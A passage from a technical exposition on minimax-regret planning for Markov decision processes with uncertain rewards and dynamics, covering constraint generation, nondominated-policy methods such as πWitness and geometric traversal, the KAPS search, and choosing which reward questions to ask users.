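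Dynamic programming rests on Bellman equations, which express the value of a state through the values of its successors. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes derive one for regret in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. They work with costs and a goal state, but the equation looks much the same for discounted rewards. Fix a reward function, and let V*(s) be the best value achievable from state s. The gap of an action is what the system loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

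gap(s, a) = V*(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′).

The regret of a policy π from state s is then

reg(s) = Σ π(a | s) [gap(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) reg(s′)],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Adding up the gaps along the way gives the whole regret, because each V*(s′) that one step subtracts reappears with the opposite sign in the next.

When h = 5 and k = 4, the best value is 50 from the hall and 44 from the kitchen, where the best action is to drive back. If the robot's policy is instead to move to the kitchen and stay there, the drive has a gap of 50 + 1 − 0.9 × 44 = 11.4, and each step of cleaning there has a gap of 44 − 4 − 0.9 × 44 = 0.4. The discounted number of cleaning steps is 9, so the policy's regret is 11.4 + 9 × 0.4 = 15, as before.

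For a fixed model of rewards and transitions, the equation is exact. Rigter and colleagues plan under uncertainty by letting an adversary pick a model from a list after each action and looking for the action that minimises the resulting regret. They claim that this finds an exact minimax-regret policy if the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs, meaning that fixing the costs and transitions for one pair does not restrict those for any other. The rectangle for h and k meets this condition, but would not if the user added the constraint that k is at least h. They argue that an adversary choosing separately for each pair can produce only combinations that an independent set already contains.

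The claim is too strong. Their method returns a deterministic policy, but the minimax-regret policy in the flat is randomised. The method's adversary reacts to the action the planner has taken, so it can exploit each random draw.

The method can also go wrong when policies are deterministic. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter a building by either of two doors. From each door it can take the stairs, which cost 2, or a shared lift, which costs either 1 or 3. Only the lift's cost is uncertain, so the independence condition holds trivially. If the robot takes the lift from one door and the stairs from the other, it loses 1 at one door and nothing at the other, whatever the lift costs, so its maximum regret is 0.5. The recursion gives 1 because it lets the adversary set the lift's cost to 3 at the door where the robot takes it and 1 at the other.

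The error arises because an action's gap depends on the best value from each state, which depends on costs elsewhere in the problem, so the gaps are dependent even if the costs are independent. This can lead to the wrong policy. If the stairs cost 1.9 instead of 2, the recursion selects the stairs at both doors, with a maximum regret of 0.9, although using the lift from one door would reduce it to 0.55. The recursion does give an upper bound on a policy's maximum regret, since the adversary can pick the same model at every step.

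### Making the adversary commit for several steps

For uncertainty that is not independent, the method is approximate, and Rigter and colleagues tighten it with n-step options. An option is a plan that the system follows for n steps, and the adversary can switch models only when a new option begins. In the example with two tasks, a two-step option prevents the adversary from changing what the users want between tasks, so the mixed plan correctly gets a regret of 1. As n grows, the calculation approaches true maximum regret, and multiplying n by a whole number never worsens the best upper bound.

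Longer options take more computation. To choose each one, the planner solves a mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers). The program's size grows exponentially with n, and the solution time may grow exponentially with that size. The total number of states affects only the number of programs.

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem, all with dependent uncertainty, so the experiments do not test the claim of exactness. The 250 medical problems required choosing among three treatments each day for patients who might respond differently. In a disaster-rescue problem, an agent crossed a grid without knowing exactly where the swamps and obstacles were. In the third, an underwater glider navigated the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time of day, with 12 hourly forecasts of the currents as the possible models.

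Rigter and colleagues' method generally had a lower maximum regret than the alternatives, including worst-case planning and an earlier approximation that compares each action only with the other actions available at that moment. The exception was a mixed-integer program by Ahmed and colleagues that finds the best deterministic policy depending only on the state. It did well on small problems but found no solution to the medical ones within the 600-second limit. With longer options, Rigter and colleagues' method did better than this program too. They attribute this to the options' limited memory, which lets actions depend on the time step as well as the state. On 100 models not used in planning, the method still did well in the medical and rescue problems, but its advantage was less clear for the glider.

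Lutz and colleagues later compared the three-step version with their own exact search on 13 problems. It matched the lowest known maximum regret on six of them and did worse on the other seven. Its maximum regret was 0.57 in a rescue problem, where the optimum was 0.34, and 38.9 in a taxi problem, where the optimum was 12.5. A simple heuristic, which solves each possible MDP separately and keeps the resulting policy with the smallest maximum regret, achieved 21.3 on the taxi problem. However, Lutz and colleagues limited every method to policies that depend only on the state, which removes the memory that Rigter and colleagues consider crucial.

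## Algorithms for finding a minimax-regret policy

A linear program with one constraint for each vertex of the feasible reward set R finds a minimax-regret policy, but most of the constraints usually don't affect the answer. In the cleaning robot example, the best policy reaches its maximum regret at only two of the four vertices of R, and leaving out the other two would not change the minimax regret. Algorithms for larger problems therefore work with a short list of rewards and add to it only when necessary.

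### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier alternate between two optimisation problems, an approach known as Benders' decomposition. The master problem finds the best policy against the rewards on the list, and the subproblem looks for a reward that is missing from it. Each round has three steps:

1. Solve the master problem, which is to minimise δ subject to f ∈ F and V*(r) − r·f ≤ δ for every reward r on the list. This is a linear program, because each V*(r) is already a known number.
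2. Solve the subproblem, which is to find the maximum regret of f over the whole of R and the witness reward at which it occurs.
3. If the maximum regret equals δ, stop. Otherwise add the witness reward to the list and start again.

For the warehouse robot with policies A (fast), B (careful) and C (compromise), the procedure takes three rounds. The list starts empty, so any policy solves the first master problem. Suppose the planner picks C.

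| Round | Rewards on the list | Policy from the master problem | δ | Maximum regret | Witness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | C | 0 | 6.5 | r₁ |
| 2 | r₁ | A | 0 | 3 | r₂ |
| 3 | r₁, r₂ | A with probability 2/3, C otherwise | 2.17 | 2.17 | r₁ or r₂ |

In the second round the planner considers only r₁, under which A has no regret. Solving the subproblem then shows that A loses 3 under r₂, so the algorithm adds r₂ to the list. In the third round the two numbers are equal, and the mixture of A and C is a minimax-regret policy.

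The true minimax regret always lies between the two numbers. The master problem ignores some of the rewards, so δ can't be too high, and the maximum regret of an actual policy can't be lower than the smallest one possible. A planner that runs out of time after the second round can therefore use A, knowing that its maximum regret is 3 and that no policy can have a negative one. (A later round may produce a worse policy than an earlier one, so the planner should keep the best so far.)

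The procedure must end because R has finitely many vertices and the subproblem can always return one of them. If it returns a vertex that is already on the list, the master problem has limited the regret there to at most δ, so the stopping test succeeds.

In principle the list could grow to include every vertex of R, but Regan and Boutilier found that relatively few reward functions were enough. They tested 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. Each of the 50 state-action pairs had its own reward interval, so R had 2⁵⁰ vertices. The gap between the two numbers shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

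### The subproblem as an integer program

Almost all the computing time goes into the subproblem, which is the NP-hard part. Xu and Mannor and, independently, Regan and Boutilier remove the product r·g of the adversary's two choices by describing the rival through its values instead of its frequencies. In the version that Xu prints, the program has to

maximise Σ α(s) v(s) − r·f

subject to r ∈ R and, for every state s and action a,

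q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

q(s, a) ≤ v(s) ≤ q(s, a) + M(1 − z(s, a)).

Here v(s) is the rival's value from state s, and q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and following the rival afterwards. Each z(s, a) is 0 or 1, and it equals 1 for exactly one action in each state. M is a large constant.

The program maximises v, so v needs an upper limit. For the action with z(s, a) = 1, the term with M disappears and v(s) must equal q(s, a), so the rival earns only what that action brings. For all other actions, M is large enough to make the upper limit irrelevant. The lower limits ensure that the chosen action is the best one. Everything is linear except the requirement that z is 0 or 1, so this is a mixed-integer program, which standard solvers accept.

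The choice of M matters because smaller constants leave a solver less room for solutions that are artifacts of M. Xu uses the largest feasible reward divided by 1 − γ, which is big enough if no reward is negative. A planner can ensure this by adding the same constant to every reward, which leaves all regrets unchanged. Regan and Boutilier calculate a separate M for each state-action pair. They subtract the action's value with every reward at its lower limit from the state's optimal value with every reward at its upper limit. In the flat, where a step of cleaning is worth 0 to 5 in the hall (h) and 4 to 6 in the kitchen (k), Xu's constant is 60, while Regan and Boutilier's range from 18 to 29.5.

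Even so, the program has one integer variable per state-action pair, and in Regan and Boutilier's tests the solution time grew faster than the number of states. They concluded that the exact method is feasible only for small MDPs.

### Relaxing the integer program

Regan and Boutilier address this by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the subproblem into an ordinary linear program. The values v are then unreliable, because the value of an action with z(s, a) = 0.6 may include an extra 40% of M. But the reward function the program selects is still a member of R, so Regan and Boutilier discard v, keep the reward function, and solve an ordinary MDP to find what the best policy for that reward actually earns.

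The policy that stays in the hall with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves to the kitchen has a true maximum regret of 13.5, at h = 5 and k = 4. With Regan and Boutilier's constants, the relaxed program gives a regret of about 91, far too high for a problem where no policy earns more than 53. But it still selects the correct corner, h = 5 and k = 4, and solving the MDP for those rewards gives the true regret of 13.5.

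The relaxed program may select a feasible reward that is not the worst one. Across 100 random MDPs, Regan and Boutilier found that its average relative error did not increase with the number of states. When they used it inside constraint generation, the resulting minimax regret was off by well under 10% on average. The relaxation also made the data-centre problem with 900 state-action pairs practical to solve, at under three seconds per computation.

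A relaxed subproblem can only underestimate a policy's maximum regret, so the procedure may stop too early, and Regan and Boutilier warn that it may not converge to the right answer. The master problem still gives a valid lower bound on the minimax regret, but the planner no longer has an upper bound on its own policy's maximum regret. The planner could restore that bound by solving the exact subproblem once at the end.

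Regan and Boutilier also tried alternating between the adversary's two choices, finding the best rival for a fixed reward and then the best reward for that rival. Each step is a linear program, and the results were about as good. But this method can get stuck. If it starts from h = 0 and k = 6 in the example above, the best rival moves to the kitchen, and the best reward for that rival is again h = 0 and k = 6, so the method stops with a regret of 5.3.

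### Following the slope instead

Xu and Mannor use the same integer program in a different way. A policy's maximum regret is a convex function of its frequencies f, and if r* is the witness reward, the function's slope at f is −r*. The planner can therefore reduce its maximum regret by moving f in the direction of r*, which earns more under the reward where its regret is currently largest. In round n, their algorithm finds the witness reward, replaces f with f + r*/n, and then moves to the nearest point of F, because f + r*/n may not correspond to any policy. Finding the nearest point is a convex quadratic program, which is easy to solve.

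Starting from A, the warehouse planner would shift towards policies that do well under r₂. Once the shift is large enough, r₁ becomes the witness reward and the next step goes back towards A. The steps shrink as n grows, so the swings become smaller.

Constraint generation seems to make better use of a computationally demanding subproblem, because it keeps every witness reward, while Xu's slope method uses only the latest one and then discards it. The slope method also has no stopping test and gives no lower bound for comparison, and Xu reports no experiments with it.

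### Replacing the integer program with small linear programs

A planner can avoid integer variables altogether if it knows the nondominated policies, because the adversary's best rival is always one of them. For each nondominated policy g, the planner solves

maximise r·(g − f) subject to r ∈ R,

a small linear program whose result is the pairwise maximum regret of f against g. The largest result over all g is the maximum regret of f, and the r that produces it is the witness reward. In the second round of the warehouse example, the planner holds A. B's greatest advantage over A is 3 and C's is 2.5, so the maximum regret is 3.

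Regan and Boutilier introduced this method in 2010 and compared it with three others on very small random problems with 5 actions and 3 to 7 states. Xu and Mannor's single large linear program, which contains every nondominated policy, took more than 100 seconds when there were over 1,000 such policies. Regan and Boutilier reduced its number of variables by having the planner choose frequencies instead of mixing weights, but this helped only slightly. Constraint generation with the integer program became faster than both as the number of states grew. Constraint generation with small linear programs was fastest, taking roughly a tenth as long as the integer version.

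The planner still has to find the nondominated policies. When every state-action pair has its own uncertain reward, even a problem with only a few states can have more than 1,000 of them.

### How πWitness builds the list

Regan and Boutilier's algorithm for this task, πWitness, relies on a standard fact about MDPs. If a policy is not optimal for a reward r, then there is a state s and an action a such that taking a once in s and following the policy afterwards earns more under r than following the policy from the start.

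An algorithm can check whether a list of nondominated policies is complete by testing only the one-action changes to the policies already on it. If the list is incomplete, then for some feasible reward r, even the best policy on the list, f, is not optimal. Some one-action change to f therefore earns more than f under r, and so more than every other policy on the list.

The algorithm starts with the optimal policy for an arbitrary feasible reward. It then takes each policy f on the list and each state-action pair in turn, works out the frequencies f′ of the changed policy, and solves a linear program:

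maximise δ subject to r ∈ R and r·(f′ − g) ≥ δ for every g on the list.

If δ is positive, the program has found a reward for which no policy on the list is optimal. The algorithm solves the MDP for that reward and adds the optimal policy to the list, rather than f′, which only shows that the list is incomplete. It repeats the test until no change to any policy gives a positive δ.

In the flat, the optimal policy for the midpoint rewards h = 2.5 and k = 5 is to move to the kitchen, which is worth 9k − 1. One possible change is to clean the hall for one step before moving, which is worth h + 0.9(9k − 1). According to the linear program, this change gains most at h = 5 and k = 4, where it raises the value from 35 to 36.5. The optimal policy for those rewards is to stay in the hall, which is worth 50, so that policy is added to the list. Cleaning for one step and then moving no longer helps,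 because its value is a weighted average of the values of the two policies on the list. No other change helps, so the flat has two nondominated policies, and the planner needs only two small linear programs to compute any policy's maximum regret.

The name comes from Witness, an algorithm for problems in which a system cannot observe its own state and keeps a probability for each possible state. The value of a plan in those problems is linear in the probabilities, just as the value of a policy here is linear in the reward.

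πWitness is efficient relative to the length of the list it produces, since its running time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, inequalities and nondominated policies. So minimax regret is easy to compute in any class of problems with few nondominated policies. How many there are depends much more on the number of uncertain reward parameters than on the size of the MDP. When the reward depended on just two binary features of the state, Regan and Boutilier's average list grew only from about 3.5 to 11 policies as the number of states rose from 4 to 64. They then fixed the number of states at 64 and varied the reward, with 20 random problems for each setting:

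| Dimension of the reward | Mean number of nondominated policies | Mean running time of πWitness (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 760 | 1,178 |
| 8 | 6,116 | 80,642 |

The last running time is more than 22 hours. Running times varied widely between problems, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the mean at dimension 8.

### Working with part of the list

Regan and Boutilier avoid most of this cost by stopping πWitness early. Leaving out policies weakens the imaginary adversary, so the planner underestimates its regret. How much this matters depends on the quantity

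ε = the largest gap, over all r ∈ R, between V*(r) and the value of the best listed policy under r.

They prove that the computed minimax regret is at most ε too low, and that the maximum regret of the resulting policy is at most 2ε above the true minimum. Their inequality bounds the difference between the two regrets, not the ratio, although they describe the policy as within "a factor of" 2ε.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a planner that can choose any f in F. Using a short list lowers the computed maximum regret of every policy by between 0 and ε, so the policy with the lowest computed maximum regret has a true maximum regret at most ε above the minimum. The factor of 2 covers planners that also restrict themselves to mixtures of the listed policies.

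Suppose the warehouse planner's list of rivals omits B. The largest gap is under r₂, where B earns 4 and the best listed policy, C, earns 3.5, so ε = 0.5. Against an adversary limited to this list, the best choice is A with probability 13/18 and C otherwise. The planner calculates a maximum regret of 1.81 for this policy, but the actual figure is 2.31. That is only 0.14 above the minimax regret of 2.17.

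The order in which πWitness examines policies affects how quickly ε falls. Regan and Boutilier give priority to the policies that most increased the best listed value when they were added to the list. They report that, in informal tests, this reduced the error much faster than examining the oldest or newest policies first. On random MDPs with 5 actions and a 6-dimensional reward, 500 policies were enough to bring the relative error in the computed minimax regret below 0.02 with 256 states, and 300 were enough with 128 states.

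Finding those 500 policies took nearly two hours on average, but a planner only has to do this once. Afterwards, each minimax-regret computation took less than 0.4 seconds, which is fast enough for a system that recomputes its policy while a user answers questions. The planner can also prune the list of policies as answers arrive.

### Crossing from one region to the next

Oh and Kim's *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* presents an algorithm that produces the same list with much less computation. πWitness slows down as the list grows because each of its linear programs has a constraint for every policy found so far. Geometric traversal avoids this by examining only a policy's immediate neighbors.

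Each nondominated policy is optimal in some region of R, and the regions fit together without gaps. A policy for an MDP is optimal if no single change of action improves it, which gives one linear inequality in r for each state-action pair. These inequalities determine the boundaries of the regions. In the flat, moving to the kitchen is optimal as long as cleaning the hall for one more step would not improve the policy, which simplifies to 10h ≤ 9k − 1. The line 10h = 9k − 1 is the only boundary between regions in this example.

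Geometric traversal starts at an arbitrary reward, solves the MDP and writes down the inequalities that define the region of rewards where the resulting policy is optimal. It then reverses one inequality at a time, keeps the others, and uses a linear program to look for a feasible reward on the other side of that boundary. If there is one, the algorithm solves the MDP there and adds the optimal policy to its list if it is new. The size of these linear programs does not depend on how many policies the algorithm has found, so the total time grows in proportion to the length of the list. In tests on random problems, geometric traversal was typically several orders of magnitude faster than πWitness.

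An approximate version needs no linear programs at all. It draws a random straight line through R, follows it from region to region, and starts again with a new line when it reaches the ends. The following averages are for problems with 64 states, 5 actions and a 4-dimensional reward, which had about 10,700 nondominated policies:

| Error in minimax regret | Approximate traversal: seconds | Policies found | πWitness stopped early: seconds | Policies found |
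|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 19 | about 575 | 147 | 56 |
| Below 5% | 26 | 730 | 243 | 72 |
| Below 1% | 33 | 842 | not within 20 minutes | – |

The approximate version was faster but collected about ten times as many policies for the same accuracy, because it has no rule for deciding which regions matter most. Each later regret computation takes time proportional to the number of policies. The random lines should therefore be better for computing minimax regret once, but the shorter list from πWitness may be better for recomputing it after every answer from a user.

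### Sampling when the dynamics are also uncertain

All these methods assume that the transition probabilities are known. *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) addresses problems where they are unknown by replacing the infinitely many possible models with a finite sample. Each sampled model specifies every transition probability and reward over a fixed number of time steps, so it can represent dependence between states, such as bad weather that slows a robot everywhere. The planner then minimises its maximum regret over the sampled models.

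This is still a hard problem, because a policy's value in each sampled model contains products of two unknowns, the probability π of taking an action and the value v of taking it. If the policy has to be deterministic, π is 0 or 1, and a large constant M removes the product much as it does in the regret subproblem. For randomised policies, Ahmed and colleagues use the identity

πv = ((v + π)/2)² − ((v − π)/2)²

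and approximate each square by a chain of straight segments. More segments make the approximation better and the program larger, and they derive a limit on the resulting error in regret.

The program also grows with the number of sampled models, so Ahmed and colleagues draw more samples than they can use and keep those whose optimal policies differ most from each other. They discard an action only if, in every sample, its best possible value is no higher than the worst possible value of the same alternative action. An action that is not optimal in any sample may still be useful, for the same reason that C belongs in the warehouse robot's best mixture although it is optimal under neither r₁ nor r₂. The resulting guarantee covers only the sampled models, so Ahmed and colleagues separately estimate how the policy would perform on other models.

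One approach to larger problems replaces regret with quantities that are easier to minimise. Cumulative expected myopic regret adds up, over all time steps, how far the immediate reward of each action falls short of the best immediate reward in the same state. The exact Bellman equation for regret compares long-term values instead. If the uncertainty is independent from state to state and step to step, a planner can minimise the maximum cumulative expected myopic regret by dynamic programming, solving one small linear program per state and time step. This advantage disappears when the uncertainty is dependent.

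Myopic regret considers only immediate rewards, and it gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on true regret. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with a row of three cells in which only the last one has a reward. Staying in the first cell has no myopic regret, since no action there gives an immediate reward. The same problem occurs in the flat. Driving always has a reward of −1 and cleaning the hall never has a negative reward, so a robot that stays in the hall has no myopic regret under any reward hypothesis. Its true maximum regret is 53, the highest of any plan that includes cleaning.

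With their other substitute, one-step regret, the planner seeks a policy that it cannot improve by changing its actions at a single time step. Revising only the actions at step t does not change the rewards before t, the probability of being in each state at t, or the values of what happens after t. The policy's value in every sampled model is therefore linear in the action probabilities at step t, so a linear program can find the best revision. The algorithm starts from a random policy, works backwards through the steps, updates the state probabilities and repeats until the improvement is negligible.

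The result is only a local optimum. In the row of three cells, staying put everywhere is also one-step optimal, because the robot needs two moves to reach the reward and changing a single action doesn't get it there. A random starting policy makes this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

On two benchmarks, inventory control and disaster rescue, minimising one-step regret consistently gave the lowest maximum regret. In inventory control, where dynamic programming was possible, minimising myopic regret came second. Both did better than the program that minimises regret directly, which could handle only a limited sample and had to approximate the products.

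### An exact search over policies

Lutz and colleagues return to minimising regret itself. Their algorithm, KAPS, takes a finite list of models that may differ in rewards, transitions and starting states, and finds the best deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The smaller of their disaster-rescue problems has 32 states and 8 actions, so there are 8³² (about 10²⁹) such policies. KAPS uses branch and bound, which splits the policies into groups and discards any group that provably contains no policy better than the best found so far.

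A group consists of all policies that obey certain restrictions, such as "go north in state 5" or "do not go east in state 9". KAPS computes a lower bound on the maximum regret of every policy in the group. It solves each model separately under the restrictions and compares the result with that model's unrestricted optimum. The largest shortfall over all models is the bound. This bound is optimistic because the policy may differ from model to model.

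For example, suppose the robot has three tasks worth 3, 5 and 6, each of which it can do quickly or carefully, and KAPS has already found a policy with a maximum regret of 8. Any policy that does the tasks worth 5 and 6 quickly has a regret of at least 11 if the users want care, so KAPS can discard all such policies without checking how they do the task worth 3.

When KAPS cannot discard a group, it averages the models, solves the averaged model under the group's restrictions and tests the resulting policy on the original models. This often produces a good policy early, which makes later groups easier to discard. Among the states without a fixed action, KAPS then picks the one this policy visits most and splits the group in two, so that one part requires the policy's action there and the other forbids it.

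Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS with five other methods on 13 problems, with a limit of five minutes on a laptop. The problems had between 6 and 501 states, 3 to 8 actions and 5 to 20 models. These are the maximum regrets for six of them:

| Problem | States | Models | Myopic regret | Mixed-integer program | KAPS | Time for KAPS (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 18 | 6 | 31.5 | 5.92 | 5.92 | under 1 |
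| Disaster rescue | 32 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Large disaster rescue | 100 | 20 | 3.56 | 9.28 | 1.06 | 300 (limit) |
| Frozen lake, 7 × 7 | 49 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 300 (limit) |
| Large maintenance | 501 | 18 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 9 |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 197 |

KAPS had or tied for the lowest maximum regret on 11 of the 13 problems, and on the other two its regret was within 0.01 of that of the integer program Ahmed and co-authors published in 2013. The two exact methods differed more clearly in how often they proved their policy optimal. KAPS did so on nine problems and the integer program on three. In the large maintenance problem both found the same regret, but the integer program's lower bound was still 98% below it after five minutes, so a planner using it alone would not have known that the policy was optimal.

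Lutz and colleagues, who developed KAPS, ran the comparison with their own implementations of the other methods. "Optimal" here means optimal among deterministic policies that depend only on the state. They acknowledge that randomised policies may do better on some problems, and say they chose deterministic ones mainly because these form a finite set.

The simpler theory of uncertain rewards applies to one of the KAPS benchmarks, a maintenance problem in which a machine wears out. Its 18 models differ only in the cost of a repair (three possible values) and of a replacement (six values). Because the transitions are the same in every model, a policy's regret is convex in the two costs and reaches its maximum at one of the four extreme combinations, so the other 14 models can't raise that maximum. A single linear program with four regret constraints would find a randomised policy whose maximum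 regret is at most that of the KAPS policy. KAPS is more useful where the transitions differ, as in the disaster-rescue and taxi problems.

### Preparing more than one policy

Lutz and colleagues designed KAPS for a planner that must prepare its policies in advance but will learn the true model just before it acts. A rescue team, for example, may survey the site before it sets out, but cannot train for every possible layout. If the team prepares k policies and picks the best one after the survey, its regret in each model is that of the best prepared policy for that model, and its maximum regret is the largest of these values.

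To choose the k policies, KAPS must decide which models will share a policy. An outer search assigns models one at a time to k groups, and the search over policies finds the best policy for each group. Adding a model to a group can never reduce that group's minimax regret, so the outer search can discard a partial assignment as soon as one group's regret exceeds that of the best complete solution found so far. It assigns the models that conflict most with others first, so that it detects bad groupings early.

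On every benchmark, regret fell most when a second policy was added. The second policy eliminated regret in the power-management and frozen-lake problems and reduced it substantially in the others, while further policies brought smaller gains. With two policies, KAPS proved optimality within about 100 seconds on larger maintenance problems of every size tested, up to 501 states or 100 models.

*Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) also divides a set of MDPs into groups that share a policy. According to Lutz and colleagues, it looks for policies that reach a goal with at least a required probability, and it does not fix the number of policies in advance. It suits a planner with a clear standard to meet, while KAPS suits one that can prepare only a limited number of policies and wants to lose as little as possible.

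## Using regret to choose which reward questions to ask

Computing a minimax-regret policy also gives the most a planner could lose by using it. If that loss is too large, the planner can ask the user about the rewards, and the same computation helps identify which questions are worth asking.

### The questioning loop

Regan and Boutilier alternate between planning and asking:

1. Compute the minimax-regret policy for the current feasible reward set R.
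2. If its maximum regret is no higher than an acceptable level τ, stop and use the policy.
3. Otherwise, choose a question and put it to the user.
4. Add the answer to R as a new constraint and return to step 1.

A truthful answer only removes reward functions from R, so minimax regret cannot rise. If R′ is the part of R that remains, MMR(R′) ≤ MMR(R).

True regret, the policy's regret under the actual reward function, can rise after the user truthfully answers a question. In the flat, staying in the hall earns the cleaning robot 10h and moving to the kitchen earns 9k − 1, with h between 0 and 5 and k between 4 and 6. The minimax-regret policy stays in the hall with probability 15/68 (about 0.22) and has a maximum regret of 11.7. If h is actually 2.6 and k is 5.9, staying earns 26.1 less than moving, so the policy's true regret is 5.8. The planner asks whether h is at least 2.5, and the user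 truthfully says yes. This rules out the lower values of h, so the new policy stays in the hall more often, with probability 15/43 (about 0.35). The maximum regret falls to 9.8, but the true regret rises to 9.1.

Such setbacks are limited because true regret cannot exceed maximum regret while the actual reward is in R. A planner that reaches a maximum regret of zero has found an optimal policy, even if many of the rewards are still largely unknown.

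The level τ depends on how much the user's time is worth. Minimax regret equals the largest value that perfect information could have under any prior over R, so further questions are not worthwhile once minimax regret is lower than the value of the time it takes the user to answer one.

### Which reward to ask about

In their experiments, Regan and Boutilier use bound queries ("Is the reward for this state-action pair at least b?"). They set b to the midpoint of the interval in which the reward could lie, so either answer halves the interval. The planner then only has to choose which state-action pair to ask about.

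The gap Δ(s, a) is the highest value that r(s, a) takes in R minus the lowest. Under the halve-largest-gap rule, the question is about the pair with the largest gap. The current-solution rule also depends on how much the reward matters to the plan. In its simpler form, the question is about the pair with the largest product Δ(s, a)f(s, a), where f(s, a) is the frequency of that pair under the minimax-regret policy.

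Suppose that three rewards are uncertain:

| Reward | Gap | Frequency | Current-solution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Third | 6 | 2 | 12 |

Under halve-largest-gap, the next question is about the first reward, although the policy never collects it. Under current-solution, it is about the second reward, which has the smallest gap but contributes most to the uncertainty about the policy's value.

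A reward that the current policy, f, never collects can still matter if a rival policy would collect it. In their 2009 experiments, Regan and Boutilier therefore weighted the gap between each reward's upper and lower bounds by the larger of f(s, a) and g(s, a), where g is the best policy for the witness reward. If neither policy visits a state-action pair and each reward has its own interval, no answer about that pair can reduce f's maximum regret, because g still has the same advantage over f.

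Both forms of the rule only estimate how useful a question is. The flat is small enough to calculate what each answer would actually achieve:

| Question | Gap | Frequency | Score | Minimax regret after a yes | Minimax regret after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is h at least 2.5? | 5 | 2.21 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Is k at least 5? | 2 | 7.01 | 14.0 | 5.4 | 11.2 |

The simple rule chooses the question about the kitchen, but a "no" would barely reduce the regret from its current 11.7. The question about the hall is better because its less helpful answer reduces the regret to 9.8, and the other answer makes further questions unnecessary.

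The 2009 form may select either question because the minimax-regret policy has two witness rewards with equal regret, and the selection depends on which one the solver returns. If the rival stays in the hall, the hall scores 5 × 10 = 50 and the kitchen 14. If the rival moves to the kitchen, the hall scores 11 and the kitchen 2 × 9 = 18.

But a reward affects the rival's advantage, r·g − r·f, only through the difference g(s, a) − f(s, a). When both policies visit a state-action pair equally often, its reward cancels out, even if the pair has a high score. Weighting each gap by the size of this difference would select the hall question with either witness.

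A planner could avoid such mistakes by calculating the minimax regret after each possible answer and choosing the question whose worst answer leaves the least regret. With 50 uncertain rewards, however, this one-step-ahead rule needs 100 minimax-regret computations before every question, each of which is hard. The rule is also based only on a question's immediate effect, so it can undervalue one that would be useful in combination with a later question.

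### How many questions the rules need

Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 reward parameters. They drew the actual rewards at random, gave the planner an interval for each one, and used the actual rewards to answer its questions truthfully. To see how much of the benefit came from using regret, they also ran both rules with a planner that recomputed a maximin policy after each answer. For the current-solution rule, this planner weighted the gaps by the frequencies of its maximin policy.

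With minimax regret and the current-solution strategy, the planner reached a maximum regret of zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. The remaining questions served mainly to prove that the policy was good.

Using current-solution, the planner found optimal policies without learning most of the rewards. At the end, the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Halve-largest-gap reduced them to 15.6%, but maximum regret and true regret both fell more slowly than with current-solution. Across the 20 problems, the planner using current-solution asked no questions about most of the 1,000 state-action pairs and up to eight questions about a few important ones.

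The regret planner's policies also had much lower true regret than the maximin planner's. Except in the earliest stages, regret with current-solution gave a higher guaranteed return than either version of the maximin planner, even though maximin is designed to maximize that return. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to better questions, which removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

In a variant of the flat example, a maximin planner fails to ask a useful question. Suppose a step of cleaning is worth exactly 3 in the hall and between 2 and 6 in the kitchen. The planner stays in the hall, so the kitchen has a frequency of zero. The hall's reward has no gap, so every score is zero and the planner has no reason to ask anything. But if it asked whether a step in the kitchen is worth at least 4 and the user said yes, it would know that moving there earns at least 35, compared with 30 for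 staying.

Regan and Boutilier then turned to the data-centre problem, which has 900 state-action pairs. Maximum regret and true regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, fewer than one for every four pairs. The planner asked about 106.5 different pairs on average, or 12% of them, compared with 68% under maximin with current-solution.

For this larger problem, Regan and Boutilier used the relaxed subproblem, which can underestimate maximum regret, so a planner in practice could not treat the near-zero figure as a guarantee. The true regret is more reassuring because they measured it directly against the actual rewards.

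Maximin policies took much less time to compute, but Regan and Boutilier consider the user's effort more important as long as the wait between questions is reasonable. Halve-largest-gap is a compromise because it chooses questions without computing regret. The planner needs regret only to decide when to stop, so it can compute regret once every few questions.

All the users in these experiments were simulated and never made mistakes. Maximin was the only alternative criterion, so the results do not show how regret compares with methods that use a prior.

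### Keeping the computation fast between questions

A short list of nondominated policies makes minimax regret quick to recompute, but the result can understate the chosen policy's maximum regret by up to ε, the largest gap over R between the optimal value and the value of the best listed policy. The planner can safely stop when

computed minimax regret + ε ≤ τ.

Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), reduce ε by changing the list while the user answers questions. As R shrinks, some listed policies stop being optimal for any remaining reward. To test a policy f, the planner solves the linear program

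maximise δ subject to r ∈ R and r·f − r·f′ ≥ δ for every other listed policy f′.

If the largest δ is negative, then for each remaining reward at least one listed policy beats f, and the planner can drop f. The planner can often skip this test because it stores, with each policy, a reward for which that policy was optimal when it was added to the list. If that reward is still in R, the policy stays.

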